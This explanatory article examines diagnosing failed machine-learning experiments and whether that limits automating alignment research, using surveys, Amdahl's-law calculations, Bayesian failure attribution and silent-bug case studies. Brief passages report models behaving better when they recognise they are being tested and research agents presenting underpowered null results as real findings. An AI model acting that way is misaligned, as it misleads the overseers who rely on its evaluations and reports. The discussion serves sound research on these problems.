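# Diagnosing failed experiments and the automation of alignment research

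## What diagnosing a failed experiment involves and why it matters for alignment

Diagnosing a failed experiment means finding out why it failed and what the failure does and does not show. In machine learning, a failed experiment is a run that crashes or one that finishes without the result its hypothesis predicted. A crash leaves an error message, but a run that finishes can be harder to diagnose, because a program may train a model, score it and print a believable number even though one of its steps was wrong. Researchers used to do all of this work themselves. AI systems now also write code, run experiments and read the results, and several AI developers want them to take over much of the research on making AI safe. Some researchers think that diagnosis limits this automation more than having ideas or writing code does.

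### Alignment research and its experiments

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Some of it is conceptual and consists of arguments about how such systems might behave. The rest is empirical. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as empirical work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check, and hopes this research will then help automate the conceptual part.

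A typical empirical experiment tests whether some way of training a model removes an unwanted behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten such behaviours. One was deception, which they describe as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. Their target was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each training method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on MASK, a public benchmark for deception, and reported how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

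closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, so 1 means perfect behaviour and 0 means no improvement. A different deception benchmark was the held-out metric, meaning a score computed on data that the researcher cannot use while developing the method. Three more benchmarks, on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, tested whether training had made the model less capable.

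Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and runs with different seeds give slightly different results. A result's noise floor is how much it varies when nothing that matters has changed. To test ideas from human researchers, Chen and colleagues trained the target model with three seeds for each idea.

Alignment research has a particular difficulty because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models. Even when an experiment runs perfectly, someone has to judge what the proxy implies about the behaviour that matters.

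### The proposal to automate the work

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced an OpenAI team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They argued that existing techniques depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. With an automated researcher, the company could turn large amounts of computing power into alignment work and align stronger systems step by step. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline.

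The idea has since spread and become more concrete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could work on alignment too. At Anthropic, where Leike now works, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have built automated alignment researchers, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which propose, run and analyse experiments with little human help. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they need not align a superintelligence directly. Bowkis and colleagues describe a staged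 plan of this kind, mainly to warn of how it could fail. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities.

The systems in question are agents, which are language models that act through tools, here by writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A failure can come from the model or from its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. Because the scaffold might have caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project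 with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that model's native scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This small diagnostic step made the scaffold a less likely explanation.

### A deception score that does not move

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher expects a model to deceive less after training on examples of people correcting their own false statements. The model gives deceptive answers to 84 of 200 benchmark questions (42 per cent) before training and 82 (41 per cent) after. The researcher has used one seed, and the log contains no errors. At least six explanations are consistent with this result.

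| Explanation | What happened | Sensible next move |
|---|---|---|
| Silent bug | The scoring script loaded the old weights, so the untrained model took the test twice | Fix the script and score the right model |
| Poor settings | The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was so low that the model barely changed | Raise it and train again |
| Faulty measurement | The grader counts evasive answers as deceptive, so a shift from lying to evasion leaves the total alone | Repair the grader and rescore, without new training |
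| Noise | The method lowers deception by four points, but chance hid the gain | Use more seeds and more questions |
| Mismatched test | The training examples are about honest slips, while the benchmark is about lying under pressure | Change the examples or the benchmark |
| False hypothesis | The method does not reduce deception | Record the result and try something else |

The silent bug in the first row is an error that lets a program finish normally but makes its result wrong. Noise could easily hide a true improvement of four points, because a score of 42 per cent on 200 questions has a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or about seven points either way. The result is null, meaning that it shows no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that there is no effect.

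Agents face the same ambiguity. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* that a flat learning curve can come from a weak hypothesis, a badly chosen evaluation or a defect in the code. They describe two ways agents go wrong: repeatedly tuning the settings of a flawed design, or dropping the whole line of work along with the evidence it has produced. In the invented case, an agent might keep adjusting the learning rate while the grader was broken, or throw away a sound method because a script had loaded the wrong file.

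Real null results can likewise leave it unclear whether a method works. Wen and colleagues took a training method that their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered on small models, and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained half a point, within the noise floor. They traced the failure to a weak signal from the base model when it compared pairs of answers. But they had tried only one way of asking for the comparison, and they suspected their own set-up more than the method.

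In alignment, a wrong diagnosis can also make a model look safer than it is. Researchers often hope for a null result, such as a check that finds no loss of capability or an audit that finds no deception. If the test was too weak to detect the problem, that result is falsely reassuring. A model may also behave better because it has recognised that it is being tested. Leike considers this a real confounder for Anthropic's audits, though he thinks its effect has been small compared with the progress they recorded. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment a developer could deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

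### Four steps of diagnosis

Diagnosis begins with getting the experiment to run properly. The program may crash or run out of memory, or training may become unstable. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly because its gradients, the corrections applied to the model at each step, grow out of control. An automatic search based only on scores might abandon the method. An agent that reads the training log can change the settings, rerun the experiment and perhaps get a strong result.

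After a failed run finishes, the researcher has to assign the failure to a cause, such as a bug, noise or a false hypothesis. This step is called failure attribution. The table above lists candidate causes, and choosing among them usually takes further evidence from another seed, individual answers, or an ablation, which reruns the experiment without one component to see what that component contributed.

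Knowing why an experiment failed does not show how far the result generalises. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think the same approaches might work on more capable ones. The test may also be too insensitive to detect a real change. The capability check that Chen and colleagues used could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, because each benchmark had only 200 or 300 questions. All ten of their main runs passed, although scores for following instructions fell in every one. They therefore say that the check rules out a collapse, but do not treat a pass as proof that nothing was lost.

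The last step is to decide whether to change approach. An execution-level change repairs or adjusts the current approach, such as by fixing the scoring script or raising the learning rate, while a strategy-level change switches to another approach, such as a different training algorithm or source of data. The choice depends on the earlier steps and on the time and money left, since even a correctly diagnosed problem may take more to fix than the method is worth.

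In practice, researchers repeat these steps several times. Common ways of classifying research tasks put the steps in different categories. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Watching for trouble in a live run falls under "run", interpreting its result under "analyze", and dropping an approach under "decide". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use two categories: implementation, which includes debugging, and research taste, which includes drawing conclusions from results. A high score in either category therefore reflects only part of the ability to diagnose a failed experiment.

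### Two versions of the bottleneck claim

The claim that diagnosis is the bottleneck can mean two things. One is that diagnosis takes up most research time. If it takes a fraction *d* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else instantaneous but doesn't speed up diagnosis, the project becomes at most 1/*d* times faster. That doubles the speed if *d* is one half, but increases it by only 25 per cent if *d* is four fifths.

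*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) provides some early support for the time version. Its eight interviewees described forming hypotheses as quick, and coding and debugging as slow. But this groups writing new code with finding out why old code failed, and the interviews predate today's agents. OpenAI now reports that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and that fewer of its researchers attend the sessions where colleagues help with faulty experiments. This is mostly evidence about getting runs to work, and much weaker evidence about the other three steps.

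According to the reliability version, AI systems are worse at diagnosis than at the other parts of research, so errors get into the findings. One of Owen's interviewees said that when an agent implements a method from a paper and reports that it failed, it is hard to know whether the method does not work or the agent made a mistake.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks by eight combinations of model and scaffold. It found that the agents lacked a way to check what they had produced against what they had found, act on any mismatch, and ask whether their approach had been sound. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering without human help, but they presented negative results as real findings even though the tests were too small. However, that study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an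 AI had written the papers.

Errors of this kind can do damage even when they are rare. Suppose an agent tests 100 training methods, ten of which work, and hidden faults cause three of those ten to produce null results. If the agent makes no other mistakes, it reports 93 null results, and 90 of them are correct. Someone who checked a random sample of the 93 would probably be satisfied, even though the agent had missed three of the ten methods that work.

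Faster agents would help with the time version of the problem without necessarily helping with the reliability version, since an agent can reach a wrong diagnosis in five minutes. Improving reliability requires agents that diagnose better or someone who can check their work.

There are also rival candidates for the bottleneck:

- Ideas: some of Owen's interviewees doubted that AI could come up with methods that nobody had tried before.
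- Computing power: OpenAI expects that it may hold research back more as other obstacles shrink.
- Evaluation design: Wen and colleagues think the hard part is becoming the choice of metrics that agents can improve without overfitting.
- Judgement: Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, points to turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter.

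## How much research time goes into finding out why experiments fail

No published study appears to have measured the time spent on diagnosis separately. Some surveys have asked people to recall how they divided their time on a project, and interviewers have collected guesses from a few researchers. Both include the time spent explaining failures in broader categories such as debugging, evaluation or data analysis. Most of the figures also predate AI agents that can run experiments.

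### Surveys of project time

Building the model took a median of only 14 per cent of the time spent on a machine learning project, according to Munson's *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Between February 2010 and January 2011, 57 people each picked a system they had worked on and estimated how they and their collaborators had divided their time among six steps. The medians for the other steps were 20 per cent each for collecting data and preparing it, and 10 per cent each for changing the data's representation, evaluating performance and studying the finished model.

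Diagnosis was not among the six steps. Someone who spent a week working out why a model performed badly might have recorded it under data preparation, model building or evaluation, depending on where the fault was. Some respondents objected that modelling is iterative, which makes the time for any one step hard to estimate. Munson also told respondents to leave out computer time, and recruited them mainly through mailing lists and an online forum, so nobody knows how representative they were. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who applied machine learning around 2010 spent most of their time on something other than building models, but it does not show how much of that time went into failures. Some of the 14 per cent may also have been diagnosis.

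Recent estimates have the same gap. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions across the sciences. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 28.6 per cent of their time gathering data, 27.6 per cent analysing it, and 7.1 per cent coming up with ideas and hypotheses. Diagnosing a failed experiment would presumably count as data analysis, along with much routine statistics. The small share for ideas fits what Owen's interviewees said about machine learning.

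### Interviews with AI researchers

The eight interviews lasted an hour each, and Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), includes time estimates from a few of the participants. One said that debugging took about 70 per cent of coding time, "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging". If coding were half of a project, that would be 35 per cent of the whole. Another expected to save 60 per cent of all working time if an agent could carry out well-defined experiments. Owen's example of such an experiment happened to be implementing sparse attention, a form of the mechanism that lets language models relate distant words but needs less computation, and this participant had spent at least a month building variants of it. A third estimated the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five of the eight were broadly optimistic about how much such an agent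 would help.

Neither percentage covers diagnosis alone. The 60 per cent refers to implementing and running experiments that are already designed, and the 70 per cent refers to finding and fixing faults in code. Owen puts "deducing causes for system behaviors" under analysing results, which the participants thought harder to automate. One participant distinguished explicit errors from silent bugs, where code raises no error but gives mathematically wrong results, and thought help with silent bugs would be far more useful. Owen describes the estimates as approximate and speculative, and suggests recording researchers' screens to measure how they use their time.

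The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which a research organisation interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewees guessed how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments never had bugs. If it would go *S* times as fast, bugs take up 1 − 1/*S* of its time.

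| Guessed effect of having no bugs | Implied share of time lost to bugs |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent faster | 5 per cent |
| 30 per cent faster | 23 per cent |
| 1.5 to 2 times as fast | 33 to 50 per cent |
| 2 to 5 times as fast (two researchers) | 50 to 80 per cent |

Answers range from almost nothing to most of the work. The range may partly reflect different meanings of "bug". Forethought's interviewees pointed out that the word can mean a coding error, or can include running an experiment and realising afterwards that the question was misguided. The share of time attributed to bugs is also an imperfect measure of the time spent on diagnosis. Eliminating bugs would save the time lost to spoiled runs as well as the time spent finding the cause, but researchers would still have to explain failures due to noise or a false hypothesis.

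*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, when coding agents were already in use. The interviews covered constraints and risks, not how many hours researchers spend on each part of their work. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from executing them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the fifteen thought the difficulty with ideas was validation, meaning telling good ideas from bad ones. That skill is closer to choosing experiments than to diagnosing them, although a researcher who misreads failures will also misjudge which ideas are good.

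Practitioners often suggest a larger share. In *Building Machine Learning Systems is More Debugging Than Development*, the machine learning teacher Andrew Ng writes that debugging is most of the work. He offers this as a useful way of thinking and gives no figures. He also uses "debugging" very broadly. Engineers build a quick prototype, then debug it by looking for places where it does worse than a person would and trying to close the gap. By that definition, almost all work after the prototype is debugging, including ordinary improvements to a system that works.

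In 2018 Stanford's DAWN research group asked visitors from industry what they spent time on while debugging, and reported the answers in *Debugging Machine Learning*. The most common answers were about the training data, and almost everyone wanted to better understand how the model and the data interact. The answers help show what debugging involves, but the group did not ask how long any of it took.

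### Amdahl's law for research

Even without a measured share, we can work out how much the share would matter. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job becomes when only parts of it speed up. The limit of 1/*d* given earlier is the law's simplest case.

Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and that diagnosis takes a share *d* of it. AI makes diagnosis *k* times faster, so diagnosis now takes *d*/*k*. It makes everything else *s* times faster, so the rest takes (1 − *d*)/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole project:

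overall speed-up = 1 / (*d*/*k* + (1 − *d*)/*s*)

Suppose diagnosis takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes the rest of the work 100 times faster. If diagnosis stays as slow as before (*k* = 1), the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its original time, a speed-up of about 2.5. Diagnosis then accounts for more than 98 per cent of the remaining time. Making the other work 1,000 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.46 to 2.50. Making diagnosis three times faster, with the other work still 100 times faster, would cut the total time to 0.139 of the original and raise the speed-up to about 7.2.

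The answer depends heavily on *d*. If diagnosis takes 5 per cent of the time, about what the most sceptical of Forethought's five researchers implied for bugs, the project goes 17 times as fast even if diagnosis doesn't speed up. If it takes 80 per cent, as in the earlier example, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast. Existing evidence does not rule out either value of *d*.

Economists at Anthropic have made a related calculation for real fields. A Korean summary of their study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (PyTorchKR forum, 2026), reports that research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities, and rises by as much as 15 to 16 times if AI takes over every non-physical step. The economists present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. If diagnosis is among the steps that AI cannot yet do well, it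 accounts for some of the gap between the two figures, but the summary gives no separate figure for it.

### Where the formula misleads

A project can often continue without a diagnosis, although the formula treats it as a required step. Suppose the deception score in the earlier example failed to move because the learning rate was too low. An agent could train the model at eight different learning rates at once and keep the best, without finding out what was wrong with the original run. When runs take little compute, this can be quicker than diagnosis. It does not work if all the runs share the fault. A broken grader would spoil all eight, and the agent might conclude that the method was hopeless.

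These shares also change when AI takes over other work. Agents that run ten times as many experiments will probably produce many more failures, and each failure may take longer to explain. One of Owen's interviewees argued that researchers can debug an experiment partly because they wrote it themselves and kept track of the decisions along the way. If handing the coding to AI made each diagnosis take 50 per cent longer, *k* would be two thirds, and the speed-up in the 40 per cent example would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7. But AI could also make diagnosis faster. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI workers to write well-tested code and perhaps to log every experiment, with the reasons for it and the lessons from it. Such a log would greatly help a person trying to explain a failure.

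Training runs also take time on hardware, which faster thinking does not shorten. In a project that is 40 per cent diagnosis, 20 per cent waiting for machines and 40 per cent everything else, the waiting limits how much AI can speed up the project. The table assumes that AI makes "everything else" 100 times faster and does not shorten the waiting.

| Speed-up of diagnosis | Overall speed-up, no waiting | Overall speed-up, 20 per cent waiting |
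|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 times | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 167 | 4.9 |

Even this is too generous, because diagnosis itself often needs new runs. An agent may think of a good ablation in seconds but then have to wait overnight for the result. Survey figures are hard to put into the formula for a similar reason. Munson's respondents left out computer time, so their percentages are shares of human effort rather than elapsed time.

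### Coding output and scientists' backlogs

Researchers can test the general logic in software development, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using such tools. Their data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

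With all three kinds of tool, developers made 180 per cent more commits (recorded changes to the code) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions of a program). Similarly, the number of new apps across four app marketplaces grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing proposed changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one makes up for too little of the other, and 0.25 is low. For illustration, suppose that AI's output *A* and human effort *H* count equally at one stage and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

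output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and no increase in *A* can raise it by more than 26 per cent. Under Amdahl's law with equal shares, the limit would be 100 per cent. So in software, the human stages seem to hold back total output more than Amdahl's law predicts.

These stages differ from diagnosis, though. Code review includes looking for faults, but also waiting for a colleague and arguing about style. A developer may also have no reason to publish more versions, however much code there is. The study is good evidence that speeding up one stage moves the bottleneck to another, but it doesn't show whether the bottleneck in alignment research would move to diagnosis or to something else.

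Scientists report a similar shift. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

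The backlog consists of hypotheses that have not been tested yet, not failed experiments that still need explaining. Time spent on old failures might be delaying new experiments, but limited laboratory capacity is a simpler explanation, especially for work on cells or animals. Most alignment experiments need only computers, so any backlog there may come from a shortage of chips, of people to interpret the results, or of both.

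Codreanu told Hall that, in the same survey, 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. The figure bears on the reliability version of the bottleneck claim, but it combines time spent on failed experiments with time spent on mistakes in a literature search or a paragraph of text.

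Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) counted requests rather than hours, using data from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. Validation involves both running tests, where more laboratories or chips would help, and interpreting the results, which would benefit from better diagnosis.

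### Computing power as the limit

Most researchers Forethought interviewed thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee of their company. This would provide 900 times as much thinking, while the supply of computing power for experiments grew only at its recent rate. The researchers estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now, but they were very uncertain. If the extra thinking is treated as a 900-fold speed-up in Amdahl's law, these estimates imply that 5 to 50 per cent of the work would not get any faster.

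One interviewee said that there was already a backlog of runs, so more thinking would not bring an enormous speed-up. Another listed many things that AI workers could improve, from the model's architecture to the choice of training data, but added that testing each improvement would still take computing power. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may not improve a model as weak as GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Only an expensive run on a larger model would show that the null result on the small one does not generalise.

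Computing power also came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, while data came up in five. Some participants saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Neither study used a random sample. Forethought's five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks and discussed making AI more capable, not alignment.

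That difference matters because alignment experiments are often small. Even a modest budget would pay for hundreds of the half-hour runs that Chen and colleagues used. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time, not computing power, usually limits small experiments, and that large ones lose little time to bugs because teams test them at small scale first. Agents also sometimes stop with much of their budget unused, which a shortage of computing power cannot explain. The argument is stronger for alignment work that has to train or test the largest models.

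Diagnosis and computing power are also more closely linked than the word "rival" suggests. If a team has enough computing power for 100 runs a week and hidden faults spoil 40 of them, catching every fault before launch would raise the number of informative runs from 60 to 100, a gain of two thirds with no new chips. Forethought's interviewer raised eliminating bugs as a way around the shortage of computing power. The shortage also makes diagnosis more necessary, because the main alternative is to try several variants and keep whichever works. A team with only enough computing power for one more run has to decide first what went wrong with the last one.

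## How a failure is traced to its cause

A prediction in machine learning depends on more than the hypothesis being tested. A researcher who expects a model to deceive less after training on self-corrections also assumes that the code works as intended, the training examples are sound, the settings let the model learn, and the benchmark measures deception. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can only test hypotheses as a group, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out an illness from its effects on the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it.

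### Silent bugs in training programs

Programmers are closer to Duhem's watchmaker, because they can run one part of a program separately from the rest. This advantage is smaller in machine learning. Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. If one part of the program is faulty, the other parts can often still reduce the loss, but less well. The model then gets a lower score, as it would if the idea being tested were poor.

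*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released models. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. In one, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so the swap left their dimensions unchanged and no check on dimensions caught it. Training began at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct copy, but the loss then fell and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training.

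In 2022 a silent bug affected BLOOM-176B, a large open language model trained on 384 graphics processors. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount in *Training with Confidence* that the program capped the size of updates to certain layers on only one of the processors that held copies of them, so the copies drifted apart when they should have stayed identical. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the bug after 10 days, while investigating a different error.

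Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent errors with known causes. The user's own code caused 32 per cent of them, the training framework caused another 32 per cent, and the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware, compilers and other sources. Someone who rereads only their own code would therefore miss about two thirds of these errors. The distribution across all silent errors may differ, since the collection left out errors that nobody had explained.

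No general check can catch every silent bug, according to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), because the correct output depends on the operation, its input and the context in which a program uses it. So researchers need something trustworthy to compare with. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a popular library for training language models with reinforcement learning. A faulty line replaced a correction for each token (a word or piece of a word) with an average over the whole answer. The loss fell as usual, and nobody noticed the mistake until a contributor compared the code with the specification of the DeepSeek-V3 model.

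### The causes and their signs

Most failures of finished runs have one of five causes. Each sign in the table below makes one cause more likely, but other causes can produce the same sign.

| Cause | Sign that points to it | What else could produce the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A check with a known answer fails, such as a proven method that no longer reproduces its published result | The published result depended on settings that its paper left out |
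| Noise, or too small a test | Results differ between seeds by as much as the expected effect | A bug that makes training unstable |
| Wrong settings | The result improves when one setting changes and stays improved in a repeat run | The setting happens to avoid a bug |
| Faulty metric | The score disagrees with a careful reading of the answers | The reader and the benchmark define the behaviour differently |
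| False hypothesis | Every other check passes, and a test sensitive enough to find the effect does not find it | A fault that nobody thought to check for |

To tell a bug from noise, researchers need to know how much results vary between identical runs. At Amazon, Wen and colleagues stopped a training run of the model GLM-5.3-Flash and resumed it from its saved state. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 per cent. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 per cent, so the gap was unlikely to be chance. It arose because the optimiser, which updates the model's weights, had lost its step count when the run resumed.

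Researchers often examine the training code first, but the fault can lie in the software that runs the trained model to produce answers for scoring. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 reported issues in this kind of software. The most common symptom, at 43.8 per cent, was lower accuracy on standard benchmarks while the text still looked reasonable. A researcher who saw such a drop after a training experiment could easily blame the training method.

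A false hypothesis, in the last row of the table, often has no sign of its own, so researchers diagnose it by ruling out other causes. Their confidence in the diagnosis depends on how thoroughly they have looked for those causes. They don't have to rely on elimination if they can show directly that an assumption behind the hypothesis is wrong.

### Weighing the causes with Bayes' rule

Checks rarely settle the matter outright, so it helps to assign each cause a probability and update it as results come in. Bayes' rule gives the update:

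P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) / P(result)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before the check. P(result | cause) is the probability of the check's result if that cause is the true one. Dividing by P(result) makes the new probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1.

Suppose the deception experiment has failed and the researcher thinks exactly one of four causes is responsible. The priors, invented for this example, are 0.40 for a bug (including a broken grader), 0.25 for a test too weak to show a real effect, 0.15 for wrong settings and 0.20 for a false idea. The researcher then uses the same code to train a model with a well-established method known to have a large effect, and reproduces the published result.

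If there is no bug, the reproduction succeeds with probability 0.95, since a sound reproduction occasionally fails by bad luck. If there is a bug, it still succeeds with probability 0.30, because the fault may lie in code that only the new method uses. With a prior probability of 0.40 for a bug, the overall probability of success is 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.69. A success therefore lowers the probability of a bug from 0.40 to 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.69, or about 0.17.

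The probability that the idea is false has risen from 0.20 to 0.28, but a weak test is now the most likely cause, at 0.34. So the researcher repeats the experiment with more questions and more seeds. Suppose this larger test has a 0.80 probability of showing a gain if the original test was too weak, and 0.05 otherwise, and that it shows no gain.

| Cause | Prior | After the known method reproduces | After the larger test finds nothing |
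|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Weak test | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Wrong settings | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| False idea | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The idea is now the most likely cause of the failure, but there is still about a 62% chance that something else went wrong. The larger test made the main alternative to a bug less likely, so the probability of a bug has also gone back up, even though nobody has found new evidence of one.

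Philosophers of science developed this way of dividing blame as an answer to Duhem. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to a nineteenth-century calculation that Newton's theory could not fully explain an apparent speeding-up of the Moon. He imagined a scientist with 0.9 confidence in the theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. After the failed prediction, confidence in the theory falls only to 0.897, while confidence in the assumption falls to about 0.003. If the scientist instead starts with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, confidence in the assumption still falls further, to 0.067, while confidence in the theory falls to 0.56.

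The theory remains credible because its serious rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. In machine learning, an idea usually has a rival that does explain the failed result. If training meant to reduce deception leaves the score unchanged, the obvious rival explanation is that the training does nothing, which predicts that result. Dorling made a similar contrast with the social sciences, where a plausible rival theory often predicts the awkward result.

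The method's weak point is its priors. A sceptic who started with 0.50 for a false idea and 0.10 for a bug, and left the other two priors unchanged, would put the probability of a false idea at 0.68 after the same two tests. In *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Strevens objects that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, though he offers another Bayesian one. Mayo is more critical of the whole approach in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). She wants scientists to look for particular errors with tests that would very probably reveal them if present. In practice the two approaches overlap, because such a test also changes the probabilities a lot.

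### Choosing the next test

The larger test may have been a poor choice. A good next test is one whose result would narrow down the causes considerably and that doesn't cost much. One measure of the remaining uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each cause and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero when one cause is certain, and two bits when four causes are equally likely. The expected information from a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) used this principle to find faulty components in devices such as electronic circuits, by choosing the measurement that leaves the lowest expected entropy.

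In the invented example, the researcher's uncertainty rose slightly, from 1.90 to 1.95 bits of entropy, when the known method reproduced its result, because this made the leading suspect less likely without identifying another. The check was still worth running because a failed reproduction would have raised the probability of a bug to 0.90, and on average the check would reduce entropy by 0.37 bits.

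At that point the researcher had at least three options. Reading the saved answers and confirming which weights produced them takes half an hour. We assume this check would catch a bug, if there were one, 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Trying eight learning rates takes four hours and would produce a gain 80 per cent of the time if the settings were at fault, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Running the larger test takes six hours.

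| Next test | Expected information (bits) | Cost (hours) | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answers and check the weights | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Try eight learning rates | 0.36 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Run the larger test | 0.45 | 6 | 0.08 |

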